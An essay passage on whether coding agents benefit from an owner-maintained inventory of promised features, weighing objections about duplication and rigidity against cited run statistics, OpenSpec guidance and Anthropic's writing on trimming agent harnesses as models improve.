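A test suite doesn't normally distinguish promised behavior from internal details, so an agent can't be sure which one it has broken when a test fails. When a feature is legitimately removed, its tests are removed too, and a later reader can't tell why from the tests that remain.

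Agents also often test the wrong thing. In 75.3% of failed FeatureLoop runs, the agent either didn't check the path a user would take or checked a substitute, such as an internal function. An entry that describes what the user does makes this mistake easier to notice.

The objection is strongest for a small project whose end-to-end tests have clear names and whose owner approves every deletion. If the project also keeps a short record of removed features, the tests and that record already serve as an inventory, and a separate inventory file would mostly duplicate them.

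### Do lists freeze software?

Another objection is that an inventory makes software harder to change. Removing a listed feature requires a reason and an approval, so an agent might keep an awkward old option to avoid the extra steps. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that models already tend to delete too little. New requirements also depend on things people learn later. Of the 147 requirement groups that FeatureLoop introduced after the first stage, 85 needed new information from the user or a discovery that nobody could have made from the earlier conversation.

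OpenSpec recommends using the lightest specification that still lets someone verify the change. The default is a short description of behaviour, a clear scope and a few concrete checks. This light form is meant for most changes, and fuller specifications are for riskier work, such as changes that affect several teams, move data or involve security.

OpenSpec gives no measurements showing that this keeps projects flexible, but the advice suits an inventory. The entry for `restore` deserves detailed checks because a mistake could destroy someone's files. The wording of "Backup finished" may need no entry. The owner can also approve removals quickly and delete promises nobody needs anymore before an agent has to work around them.

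### What better agents would make unnecessary

Some of this work may become pointless as models improve. In March 2026, Anthropic described every part of a harness as an assumption about what the model can't do alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to finish early as it neared its perceived context limit, so Anthropic periodically started a fresh agent with notes from the last one. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, and the restarts had become "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*.

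The planning agent and the separate evaluator remained useful. Without the planner, even Opus 4.6 built programs with fewer features. The evaluator still caught gaps in harder tasks, such as a record button in the music program that switched on and off without recording any sound. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) treats deciding what to remove as part of designing a harness.

As agents become more capable, the inventory's use as a reminder is the most likely to fade. A more capable agent will probably look for every option before it rewrites a parser, and will need less help finding the relevant tests. It may also write a better first list than the owner could, using old discussions and users' scripts. The merge check would catch fewer lost features, but it takes few resources to keep running once the tests exist.

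The need for a record of what the owner has promised depends less on the model's abilities. Even a very capable agent can't tell from the code alone what the owner still wants or why they removed a feature. The owner also still decides whether to approve a removal, unless they delegate that decision.

The owner can find out which parts still help by removing one at a time, as Anthropic did after a more drastic simplification of its harness failed. For example, the owner could stop showing the agent the inventory for a month but keep the merge check. If the check rejects no more pull requests than before, the agent probably doesn't need to read the inventory, and the owner can keep it as a record without showing it to the agent.
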